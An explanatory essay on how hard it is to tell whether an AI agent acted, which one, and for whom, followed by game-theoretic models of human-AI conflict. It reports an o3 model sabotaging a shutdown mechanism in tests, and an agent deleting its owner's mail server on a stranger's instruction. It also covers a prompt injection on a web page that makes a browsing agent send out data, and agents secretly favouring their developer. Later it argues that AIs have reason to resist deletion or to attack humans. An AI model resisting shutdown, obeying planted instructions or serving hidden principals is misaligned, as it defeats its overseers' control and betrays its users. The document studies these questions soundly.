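# AI agents that act for others, and the difficulty of knowing who is acting

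## Principals, agents and the three questions about who acted

An AI agent is software that takes a series of actions toward a goal, with little human direction between them. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of text-producing program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People and companies use agents to answer customers, book travel, buy goods, write code and test computer systems for weaknesses. Agents often deal with people who did not choose them and who may be unable to tell whether an AI acted, which agent it was or whom it acted for. Legal scholars and security researchers have studied this problem, mostly under different names.

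*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop: it plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and begins again. A program that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent under this definition. The language model does the planning, and a layer of ordinary software, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back.

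Because of the loop, a person can give an agent a goal and leave it to choose the steps. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks an agent to find a flight home in time for a daughter's recital, and to reschedule a dentist's appointment if it clashes. With older software, the parent would have chosen each page and pressed each button. The agent now makes those choices, so the parent doesn't know in advance which sites it will visit or what it will write to the dentist.

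### Acting for a principal

A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The term comes from the law of agency. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares the legal idea of an agent with the one used in computer science. In American law, an agency relationship arises when a principal agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person consents. The principal does not have to spell out the agent's authority. For example, an agent told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier. But an agent who spends $150 when the limit was $100 may have to pay the extra $50. Software also acts on instructions and fills in their gaps, but it has not consented to the relationship, and a court cannot make it pay for overspending.

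Several other parties can be involved in a single act. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that floods another company's servers with requests. Suppose a shoe shop wanted its rivals' prices and hired a contractor to run the agent. The shop is the principal. The contractor is the operator because it deployed the agent and holds the account the agent runs under. The shop assistant who typed the request is the user, and the company that hosts the language model and logs each call to it is the vendor. If the agent started a helper for each rival's website, the helpers are sub-agents. The company with the flooded servers is the affected party.

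Often one person is user, operator and principal at once, as when a householder runs an agent on a private subscription. But the user can also be the party the principal is dealing with. Riedl and Desai cite an airline's chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The customer was the user, and the airline was the principal.

Cheong and colleagues doubt that "the principal" refers to any one party. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions that the user never sees, and all of them shape what it does. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the more expensive offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. It is unclear whether the agent acted for the user or the company. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports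 that the legal scholar Lior would look at who was involved, who had supervisory power and who could directly control the agent's actions. In this case, those tests may well point to different parties. This is a strong objection to applying agency law to software unchanged. It is a weaker objection to asking who set the task and under whose account the agent ran, since those facts can be recorded, although a complete record of the shopping case would still name both the user and the company.

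### Three questions, and how they come apart

Establishing who acted can involve three questions: was it an AI, which agent was it, and for whom did it act? Most of the technical and legal writing concentrates on the last two. Reid and colleagues separate causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies whoever authorised it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for a national identity system in China, makes the same distinction. It requires a tracing scheme to have one link from the action to the agent and another from the agent to the principal, and investigators must be able to verify each link independently. Both works deal with acts already known to be an AI's, but someone answering the telephone does not start out knowing whether the caller is an AI.

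An agent may log in with its owner's password. The log then records the owner's name, which apparently identifies the person for whom the act was done. It doesn't show whether the owner or a program acted, or which program it was. Reid and colleagues advise against the practice.

During a 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that an autonomous system was attacking it. According to Chocron and colleagues, an OpenAI evaluation had started the agents, but nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI. The connection emerged only when the two companies' investigations met.

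People can also know which agent acted but be wrong about whom it was acting for. An office assistant may work for a whole department while its log omits whose request it was carrying out. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a more serious case, in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The agent's owner was known, but that did not identify whose instruction the agent had followed.

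People can discover that a single actor is behind many acts and still not know whether that actor is an AI. Chocron and colleagues describe a romance-scam agent that converses with hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only the persona. Victims who compared notes might establish that the same actor had written to all of them without learning whether it was a human or an AI.

Even when an agent's act is traced to a specific legal person, questions remain. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* points out that this person may be a front for someone else. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the legal questions that arise for every act of an agent. The first is "for which legal person does it act?", followed by whether that person had the authority and the capacity to do the act.

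### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) divide the problem differently, into thin and thick identity. Thin identity links an AI's action to a human principal. They compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers, so that investigators can tie a payment to a person. Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent, with its own stable and coherent goals, from others.

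Thin identity is therefore close to the question "for whom did it act?", and thick identity is a demanding version of "which agent was it?". A serial number on each running copy would let an engineer identify which copy sent a message, but it would provide thick identity only if each number also corresponded to a distinct set of goals.

Arbel and colleagues want courts to be able to penalise AI agents directly when no human was in a position to prevent the harm, but a penalty works only if it falls on the right target. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whose misdeeds are always blamed on Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, or give Betty her money before a court can seize it. Only punishing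 both will then deter either, so for this purpose the twins are one agent, because their goals have changed even though their bodies have not.

Unlike the need for thin identity, the need for thick identity depends on whether penalties can influence an AI. Cheong and colleagues think that liability cannot deter a system with no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents, conscious or not, already change course when a route becomes difficult or blocked. They would give agents something to lose through an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that people own and AIs run. The two views are partly compatible, since the first describes agents as they are now and the second proposes to change their circumstances. It is still unsettled whether agents have goals that last long enough for a penalty to influence what they do.

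The question "which one?" is usually easy to answer for people because each person has one body that lasts a lifetime. A conversation with a language model, by contrast, may run on many chips in several data centres. An operator can copy an agent in a moment, with or without its instructions and memories, and delete it when the task ends. Over a long project, an agent may receive a new model, new instructions and new memories until little of the original remains. Agents that run on different companies' models can also work together so closely that the companies' names are a poor guide to where one agent ends and another begins.

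*different senses in which two ais can be the same*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several tests of sameness, including whether two actions came from the same model weights (the numbers that training sets), context, stored memory or training reward. These tests can give different answers. A company may train a monitor from the same base model as the agent it monitors, so that the two count as one AI by ancestry but two by role. Two models from rival companies have different weights but could take turns on a single task and share one reward. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* compares the situation to Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspen trees in which the number of organisms depends on why one is counting them.

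What to count as one agent seems to depend on why someone is asking, which makes the problem more manageable than it first sounds. An investigator reading logs can count instances, which are running agents that each have their own context. Someone worried that a monitor will collude with the agent it watches has reason to check whether the two share weights or training. Only a court that intends to punish the agent itself has to count goals, which nobody can yet reliably identify from a model's weights or behaviour.

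There is a little evidence on whether models treat copies as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern to copies. The evidence is weak, because telling a model about its only copy may change its behaviour for other reasons.

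### The home-network story

*How to Count AIs* opens with an invented case set in 2030. A householder's Claude app offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and the householder taps "Yes". Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, others consult a GPT-7 service, and a group of small, cheap Qwen agents examines the router and surveys nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the home's devices, coordinates with them. Twenty minutes later it announces a possible 60 per cent improvement and offers the technical details, which the householder declines.

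Three months later, two FBI agents visit the householder. The home network has been using its neighbours' access points, including one that belongs to a defence contractor, after some AI found weak security settings and entered default passwords. This may be a federal crime. The householder asks Claude to investigate, and it reports that the Qwens had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with its own AIs. An agent that gave its name as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the proposed routes, but no one claims that agent.

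The table follows the act from the tap to the inquiry. Arbel and colleagues do not describe what the contractor or the vendors could see, so those entries are inferences from the set-up.

| Step | What the parties can know | Which question fails |
|---|---|---|
| The householder taps "Yes" | The householder knows the goal but not the means | None: Claude, an AI, acts for the householder |
| Claude starts its copies and brings in GPT-7 and the Qwens | Anthropic and OpenAI can each see calls to their own models; the householder sees none of this | Which agent: there may be one Claude or eighteen |
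| The Qwens consult MeshBoost, and a Claude build authorises a route | The other agents have only the name that the build gave for itself | Which agent, and for whom: Alexa and MeshBoost both appear to have sent it prompts |
| The home network joins the contractor's access point | The contractor can see a connection and perhaps trace it to a house | All three: a person could have made the same connection |
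| The FBI and the householder look for the culprit | MeshBoost says that its AIs only relay users' data; Alexa, Claude and GPT each report that they kept to their instructions; the Qwens no longer exist | Which agent, and for whom |

The FBI quickly reaches the person whose network made the connection, but that may not be the person behind the decision. Arbel and colleagues offer one version in which a stranger tricked a copy of GPT-7 into building a network of hijacked routers through "optimisation" services, and the Qwens it directed lured an innocent Claude into helping. In another version, nobody meant any harm. A MeshBoost AI said the routers were open to the public, or one of Claude's sub-agents assumed they were. The householder faces the same visit from the FBI in both versions.

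Better records would clear up part of this. Anthropic could search its logs for the mysterious build, if it still had them after three months and the agent really was a Claude. The Qwens are harder to trace because people can run Qwen on their own machines, where no vendor keeps a log. But better records would not resolve every difficulty in the story. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the record has gaps, cases where the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find, and cases where there was no decisive step because many reasonable actions added up to the harm. If the Qwens accurately reported an access point, MeshBoost passed the report on and a Claude chose the fastest route on offer, a perfect log might show all of it and still not let anyone identify one agent as the culprit.

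An invented case can show that such a failure is possible and where it would occur, but not how often it happens. Experiments can measure how well people recognise an AI, or how they behave when they delegate to one, but under conditions that may differ from ordinary life. Surveys of agents in use describe what is on the market and how it works, but do not count harms. One example is the *2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer et al. (2026), which covers 30 widely deployed systems. Real incidents prove that the actor can be unknown at first and show how someone found out, though Reid and colleagues warn that the public record leans towards dramatic cases. The record also leaves out any act that nobody traced to an AI. Tests of identifiers and tracing methods show what works when their assumptions hold, such as that a vendor keeps logs and agrees to search them.

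## Why capable service can hide the actor

Chocron and colleagues come closest to a full explanation of why better agents might make it harder to know who acted. They argue that agents are taking over more of what people do online, that the victim and the company hosting the model each hold only part of the evidence, and that incidents arrive faster than investigators can put the evidence together. Other parts of the argument come from security research on shared logins, work on responsibility in chains of agents, and legal scholarship on whose interests an agent serves.

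### Borrowed accounts

An agent can do little for people without access to their accounts. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), states that agents may ask for login details, financial records, message histories and live control of a computer, and that wider access makes an agent more useful. Wider access also makes the agent's acts look more like its principal's, as when the agent logs in with the principal's password.

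The account may even belong to the wrong person. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines an agent that serves many users in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps and users. The agent keeps notes in a shared memory, which holds logins from 99 of those users. When someone sets a task, the software retrieves the most relevant notes and adds them to the agent's prompt. Each note contains a login and the name of the app it opens, but the text that reaches the agent may leave out whose login it is. The agent should use a stored login only if it belongs to the person who set the task, and otherwise fetch that person's own. If it uses another user's login, its calls carry that user's session token, the string an app uses to recognise someone who has logged in. The app's log then attributes the action to someone who neither performed nor requested it.

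This problem is avoidable. As *Whose Credential Is It?* points out, the software can usually identify whom it is serving when it writes a note, so keeping the owner's name in the text is a design choice. A standard method called OAuth also gives an outside program limited use of an account without the password. But Genasci Smith and colleagues report that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software, makes such authorisation optional. Borrowed logins probably persist because they are the quickest way to make an agent useful.

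### Fewer witnesses

Suppose a firm wants to collect late payments from 500 customers. An analyst draws up the list, clerks write the letters, and a supervisor reads a few and signs them all. Any of these people could later tell an investigator what happened and who ordered it. If the firm used a chatbot to draft the letters, most of these people would still be involved. If it used an agent that could do the whole job, the only witness might be the person who typed the request.

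People use agents, human or AI, partly to be free for other things, so they cannot watch everything the agents do. As a result, an agent knows things about its work that its principal does not. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, examines AI agents through this problem, called information asymmetry, and three other old problems of agency: authority, loyalty and delegation to sub-agents. A human agent remembers the job and can testify about it later, but an AI agent may no longer exist by the time someone asks.

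How far people withdraw from an agent's work depends partly on its settings. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that some agents pause for approval before each action while others run entire workflows unsupervised, and that the developer, the deployer or the user may decide how much approval an agent needs.

Even when a person must approve an agent's decisions, that person may not understand them. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that once agents produce decisions faster than people can check them, staff still formally approve the decisions, but no one both authorises a decision and understands it. It also argues that better models and more automated testing can move the point at which this happens but can't prevent it. The firm still has a record of who approved each decision, but it loses knowledge of what it approved.

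### Chains of agents

Companies have begun to arrange agents in tiers. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe manager, audit and worker agents at FedEx and a supervisor agent at Uber that manages sub-agents for writing and data charts. Each time one agent passes work to another, someone may later need to reconstruct the handover.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example of a log that omits part of the chain behind an action. Agent A gives a task to agent B. B uses a "skill", an add-on from an outside developer, and the skill calls another company's service, which returns sensitive data. The log contains B's call, but it doesn't show that A began the task or that the software selected the skill. An investigator can identify the program that fetched the data and still not know who wanted the task done. *Auditable Agents* proposes two measures. Attribution completeness is the share of actions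 for which an investigator can recover the whole chain, and attribution chain depth is the average length of the chain recovered.

People in organisations also pass work down, but *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that their chain of command settles who is finally responsible, and that groups of agents have no equivalent. The orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, is nominally in charge but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while the sub-agents control the action without knowing the wider context. When several companies are involved, *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that supply chains and outsourcing dilute accountability further.

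The chain can also include people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers agents that hire human "taskers", and argues that a decision becomes harder to trace when many actors contribute to the harm. The taskers are witnesses, but each may know about only one errand and may not know that software hired them.

A complete record becomes less likely as the number of handovers grows. If each handover has a 90 per cent chance of being recorded, independently of the others, the chance of a complete record after *n* handovers is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59 per cent for five handovers and 35 per cent for ten. For a 95 per cent chance of a complete record after ten, each handover would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of being recorded.

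Real failures are unlikely to be independent. A company that forgets to switch on logging for one agent may well have forgotten it for the rest. The table compares three cases, each with an average 90 per cent chance that a handover is recorded. In the middle case, half of all tasks run on systems that record 99 per cent of handovers, and half on systems that record 81 per cent. In the last case, a single log covers the whole task and either works or fails.

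| Handovers | Independent failures | Half good systems, half poor | One log for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 82% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 65% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 51% | 90% |

When logging failures cluster in the same tasks, more tasks keep a complete record, but the incomplete records tend to have larger gaps. With independent failures, an incomplete record of ten handovers lacks one or two of them on average, and an investigator may be able to infer the missing steps from their neighbours. If a single log holds all ten and fails, all ten are missing. An operator who wants to hide something can also switch off logging for that task alone, and then it doesn't help that 90 per cent of handovers are logged on average across harmless tasks.

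The calculation depends on the number of handovers in a row, not the number of agents. In the home-network story, Claude started seventeen copies of itself, but each copy was only one handover away. The arrangements at FedEx and Uber also appear to be only one or two layers deep, and at that depth even this crude model gives at least an 81 per cent chance of a complete record. Ten handovers in a row is a guess about where the technology is heading, and the figure of 0.9 is invented.

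*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests a way to shorten the chain. It accepts that a user cannot reasonably audit a sub-agent many steps away, and proposes "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. If an agent stopped halfway through ten handovers and the principal's answer was recorded, an investigator would have only five to trace. The stop would also restore a human step that delegation had removed. The first option, taking on liability, only makes sense if a company is answerable for the agent.

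### Evidence in different hands

Even when every party keeps good records, they may be hard to connect. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted on a web page and, as a result, begins to send out private data. The owner of the affected system sees the loss or some strange requests, but not the customer account behind them. The vendor has that account, the time, the session, and the model's input and output text, but does not see what the agent did in the outside world, which tools it used, or how the operator's software altered the text on the way.

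Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. The affected party may not know which vendor to ask. Even if it guesses correctly, the vendor can't efficiently use a complaint about strange requests on a Tuesday afternoon to find one session among the many running at the time. The operator controls the agent's software and could in principle connect the two sides, but an honest operator may not know that anything has gone wrong, and a dishonest one doesn't want to help. The Hugging Face intrusion followed this pattern. Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the two sides by planting a recognisable signal, called a canary, for the vendor to search for.

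A clumsy agent on a hosted model leaves the same divided evidence, so capability does not cause this gap. It may even help investigators. Chocron and colleagues observe that operators, including malicious ones, rely on vendors because hosted models are easy to access and among the most capable. As long as that remains true, many of the most capable agents will leave a log tied to an account, unlike agents on privately run models.

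### More acts than investigators

Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods are good enough for a single incident. Investigators can combine platform records, server logs, payments and court orders to identify the operator. But every case needs its own investigation across several organisations, with its own permissions and delays. One operator can run many agents at once, and one task may start many sessions. If 1,000 cases arrived in a month and investigators could trace only 100, the other 900 would go untraced, even if any one of them could have been traced.

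Chocron and colleagues take their evidence for this from a neighbouring field. Submissions to CVE, the public catalogue of known software weaknesses, rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. The American standards institute NIST, which adds technical details to the entries, processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. Its backlog still grew, and it had to start choosing which entries to process by risk. Chocron and colleagues also cite a projection by the consultancy Gartner that 40 per cent of business applications will contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 per cent in 2025.

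The first figure shows that experts working case by case can fall behind as reports increase, and the second is a forecast about products. Neither counts harmful acts by agents. Many more agents will probably produce more incidents, but we don't know how many of those will need a difficult investigation. Some will be easy to trace because the agent worked under its owner's name and the owner admits it.

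### Reasons to leave the actor unclear

So far, nobody has needed to want the actor hidden. But some people benefit when responsibility for a decision is vague. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call one form of this "agency laundering". By their definition, a person launders their agency when five conditions hold:

1. The person is morally responsible for what happens in some area.
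2. They ensure that something else, which may be a process, a person or an organisation, has a part in causing what happens there.
3. They credit it, openly or by implication, with qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so they obscure how far they themselves caused the result.
5. They therefore fail to account properly for events for which they are responsible.

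In the main example from Rubel and colleagues, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a field of study and has the power to do so. To avoid the anger of those who teach it, the chair appoints a committee of people known to oppose the field, then tells the protesters that the committee decided. Rubel and colleagues contrast this with a chair who expects the same result but appoints a committee out of a real commitment to democratic government. The second chair has nothing to hide, because appointing the committee is the only act that needs explaining.

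Delegation alone is not laundering. A shopkeeper might let an agent handle refunds just to save time. She would be laundering her decision if she wanted to refuse valid claims, chose an agent she knew would refuse them, and told customers that an impartial system had examined each case. A more capable agent probably makes this excuse more believable, since few customers would accept that a form letter had weighed their claim. Some experiments have also found that people are more willing to cheat through a machine when they can give it a vague goal.

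In these examples everyone knows who the chair or the shopkeeper is, but they cannot get an honest account of the decision. Rubel and colleagues discuss a real case of the same kind. In 2017, reporters at ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system offered an antisemitic category with more than 2,200 members and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had generated the categories from what users typed into their profiles. No one doubted whose system it was. Laundering therefore makes it harder to tell whom an agent acted for mainly by discouraging people from keeping records. A manager who hopes to blame the agent has a reason not to write down its instructions.

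Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* cites Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator bears the liability for a failure they could not have prevented. A record that traces a failure only to the nearest human can therefore mislead as much as one that traces it only to the machine.

Companies whose interests an agent serves alongside its user's have a different motive. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls the developers who design, build and market agents "shadow principals". Their influence over what an agent does for its user is persistent and extensive, but obscured and incomplete. Lee argues that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with such a party, and proposes adapting it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in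 the Age of Agentic AI*, extend the term to advertisers and other businesses. They credit Whitt and Schneier with the related warning that agents may become "double agents", which supposedly serve the user but subtly favour someone else.

As an example of such influence, Riedl and Desai cite OpenAI's specification published in February 2025, which told models to obey the platform first, then the developer, and then the user. They also imagine an agent that passes over the cheapest record player because another seller has promised to oppose animal cruelty, a cause the developer's training favoured. The user still gets a record player within budget, and may never learn that a cheaper one was available.

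Good service makes it harder to notice who is acting. Stocker and Lehr observe that the better an agent serves people, the more they trust and depend on it, and the more exposed they are if it turns against them. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, which buys goods from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers towards its own and its advertisers' goods, and it does not tell them how the agent weighs the alternatives. This isn't evidence that Amazon has steered anyone.

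Shadow principals would remain a problem even if every handover were recorded. The log would correctly record the shopper who made the request but omit the company whose preferences decided the choice. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosing the conflict of interest would help only a little, because the shopper may never see the options that the agent rejected. The seller cannot easily tell whom the agent serves either. Stocker and Lehr warn that in a market where agents bargain with agents, people may not know whose agent is dealing with whose.

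### Undisclosed principals before AI

People have long acted for others without saying whom, and agency law has rules for this. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), a short teaching text, sorts the cases by what the other party to a contract knows. If that party knows it is dealing with an agent and knows the principal's name, the principal is disclosed and the contract usually does not bind the agent. If it knows there is a principal but not who it is, the principal is unidentified and the contract usually does bind the agent. If it doesn't know it is dealing with an agent, the principal is undisclosed and the agent is liable as a party to the contract. Matheson's *Understanding the Agency Relationship and Potential for Contracting with an Undisclosed Principal*, a law firm's guide, explains that an undisclosed principal can come forward and enforce the contract, and that the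 other party can then sue the principal. There are exceptions, such as when the other party had shown that it would not deal with that principal.

These rules assign losses and also encourage disclosure. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that the agent is best placed to say who the principal is, and that the threat of liability gives the agent a reason to say it. A seller who never learns the principal's name can still sue the person who signed.

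These rules work by making the visible agent answerable, so they offer little reassurance when the signatory is software, which the seller cannot hold answerable in the user's place. A court could treat the AI agent as a mere tool and hold its user directly to the contract, but someone would still have to find the user. The right person may also be in dispute. *Agents of Chaos* leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the person whose message set it off, or the organisation that deployed it.

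Desai and Riedl disagree with the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who thinks that agents able to place orders should give us pause. Strangers already trade at a distance, and online sales made up 16.1 per cent of American commerce in the second quarter of 2024. An agent can't buy anything unless the seller's system accepts the order. The seller asks for a card or an account, and the bank approves or declines the payment and can often reverse a mistaken purchase. The seller therefore gets much of what it would have gained from being told whom the agent was acting for.

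The reply is convincing for ordinary purchases, because a payment check confirms that someone will pay, which is often all a shop needs to know. It doesn't help someone whom an agent harasses by telephone. Riedl and Desai themselves describe gaps. An agent may negotiate and make promises before any payment check, perhaps under instructions to conceal its principal or lie about who it is. Reservation bots book restaurant tables and resell them, and if nobody turns up, the restaurant may have nobody to charge.

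Shell companies have little or no business of their own, and their owners can be hard to find. Arbel and colleagues make a similar point about the people behind AI agents, who may be abroad, dead, unable to pay or difficult to locate. AI adds little to this way of hiding, except that it will probably make it more common. Someone has to register a shell company and open its bank account, and a human go-between expects payment and may talk. An agent can be cheaper and faster to set up than either.

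### Anonymity and records

Chocron and colleagues also concede that agents "are not inherently more anonymous than humans." Agents use many of the same accounts, networks and telephone systems as humans, and leave many of the same traces. When a human hacks someone, the evidence is also split between the victim and some distant company. Any argument that an AI's acts are inherently untraceable therefore fails.

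The remaining differences are speed, volume and the number of cases where nobody intended harm. The last may matter more than it seems. Investigators often begin by asking who had a motive, but nobody has one when a well-meaning operator's agent misreads its task. A human wrongdoer at least knows what he did, whereas the operator may learn about the harm only when an investigator calls.

Software can leave far more records than people do. An office worker's reasons for sending a letter are seldom on file, whereas an operator can store every instruction, call and result. Desai and Riedl argue that software can be stricter than human agency, because a developer can build an agent that must report to its principal, with little room to disobey, and can require it to tell the other party who the principal is. This is a strong reply to the worry about witnesses, since a complete log may be better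 than the memories of three clerks and a supervisor.

A log helps only if someone keeps it, its entries name the right person, and the person who needs it can get it. An operator can delete its own log. If someone uses a borrowed login, an otherwise accurate log will name the wrong person. A victim's request may never reach the vendor that holds the relevant entry.

Even complete records can be hard to understand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates auditability (whether someone can reconstruct an agent's actions) from legibility (whether people can understand the decisions behind them). According to Reid and colleagues, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues are concerned that agents will coordinate through compressed signals and shorthand, which are efficient but harder for people to read. That would make it difficult to learn why a group of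 agents acted, but it need not hide which agents took part, because an unreadable message may still carry its sender's identifier.

Divided evidence and the volume of acts remain the strongest parts of the argument after these objections. More logging does not by itself connect a victim's records to a vendor's, and older forms of concealment did not involve actors that an operator could copy in a moment. But the volume claim still needs a count of real incidents. Agents' use of borrowed accounts is a real weakness of present practice, but designers can remove it by giving agents their own logins. The loss of witnesses matters mainly where logs are missing or nobody reads them. Long chains matter only if, in practice, work is handed over many times and the companies that run the agents fail to record the handovers.

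## How this harm differs from harm through conflict

The harm in the home-network story could have happened without anyone wanting a fight. A large literature on dangerous AI instead starts from cases where an AI and the people around it want different things. The harm comes when they fight, when one side seizes power, or when a deal between them falls through. These accounts borrow from the study of war between states, where each side usually knows who the other is.

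### Why a deal can fail

Two countries that fight over an oilfield lose money and lives, burn some of the oil, and end up with a division they could have agreed on beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon built a model of why countries fight anyway. Goldstein applies it to people and AI systems of roughly human ability in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*.

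Suppose two sides want shares of a pot worth 1. The first side would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whatever the outcome. The first side can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.5. The second side can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it prefers any deal that gives the first side less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives the first side between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. This bargaining range is 0.2 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Goldstein instead counts the loss as the share of the pot that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the pot, the range runs from 0.48 to 0.68.

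If war is costly and both sides agree on the odds of winning, some deals are better for both than war, but each side also has to trust the other to keep the deal. Goldstein argues that humans and AIs are unlikely to agree on the odds or to trust each other.

The two sides may disagree about the odds. Suppose the first side puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while the second puts the first side's chance at only 0.4. The first side now demands at least 0.7 and the second will concede at most 0.5, so they fight. No settlement is acceptable to both once their estimates differ by more than the combined cost of the war.

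Goldstein expects AIs and humans to disagree widely about who would win a war, because nobody knows how to turn an AI's test score into a chance of military victory, and there has been no human-AI war to learn from. Biological weapons, for instance, may do nothing to software. He argues that the two sides would disagree about the odds, rather than share the same uncertainty, because they may analyse the same data differently, both have reason to bluff, and people who think of AI as a docile tool will treat their own victory as certain.

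Even two sides who agree on the odds may fight if the odds are about to change. Suppose there is one pot now and another later, and a war now would settle who gets both. Humans would win a war now with probability 0.8 but a later one with probability only 0.1, and a war still costs each side 0.1. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to them. If they wait, the AI can give them the whole first pot, but later it will have no reason to leave them more than 0.2 of the second. Waiting is worth at most 1.2, so the humans attack. The AI would promise them more of the second pot to prevent this, but they have no way to hold it to the promise.

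Goldstein thinks AI makes such shifts in power likely. AI systems become more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, as companies train them with more data and computing power, and they may eventually improve themselves. He cites a later argument by Fearon that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a gradual change, which would make sudden jumps more dangerous. Some deals also shift power themselves, as when an AI agrees to an off-switch and so weakens its position in every later negotiation.

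Goldstein also worries that a human-AI war would be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back therefore makes sense only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have gained that confidence from obvious dividing lines, such as rivers, borders and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

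### The attack-or-ignore game

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask how the law affects the danger of conflict. At present a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. If the system's goals overlap 40 per cent with the company's, and a replacement's would overlap 80 per cent, the company has good reason to replace it. This gives a system that can plan good reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals after deletion.

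In their model, each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own work. The payoffs are invented, and their ranking matters more than their size.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the AIs do, humans do better by attacking. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs don't attack, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the AIs do. The same is true for the AIs. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though both would have preferred peace. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein chose it partly because it is the hardest such game to escape. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation as well. The result depends heavily on assuming that attacking someone who isn't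 attacking you is better for you than leaving them alone.

Salib and Goldstein think threatening AIs with legal punishment would achieve nothing here, because the AIs already expect humans to switch them off. A right not to be deleted would do little better. It would help AIs only by making humans worse off, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it once it became burdensome.

Their own remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each such trade is worth only 3 to each side, while the most successful attack brings 5,000. But an attack ends the game, and trade can continue indefinitely, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001.

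That sum counts a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. If each trade is instead worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 divided by that fraction, which exceeds 5,000 only if the fraction is below 0.06 per cent. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would in general only raise the number of trades required. But parties who discount by more than 0.06 per cent per trade, or who expect the arrangement to collapse, would still do better by attacking, unless the trades became more valuable over time. Even if both parties are patient, a side that expects an attack does best to attack too.

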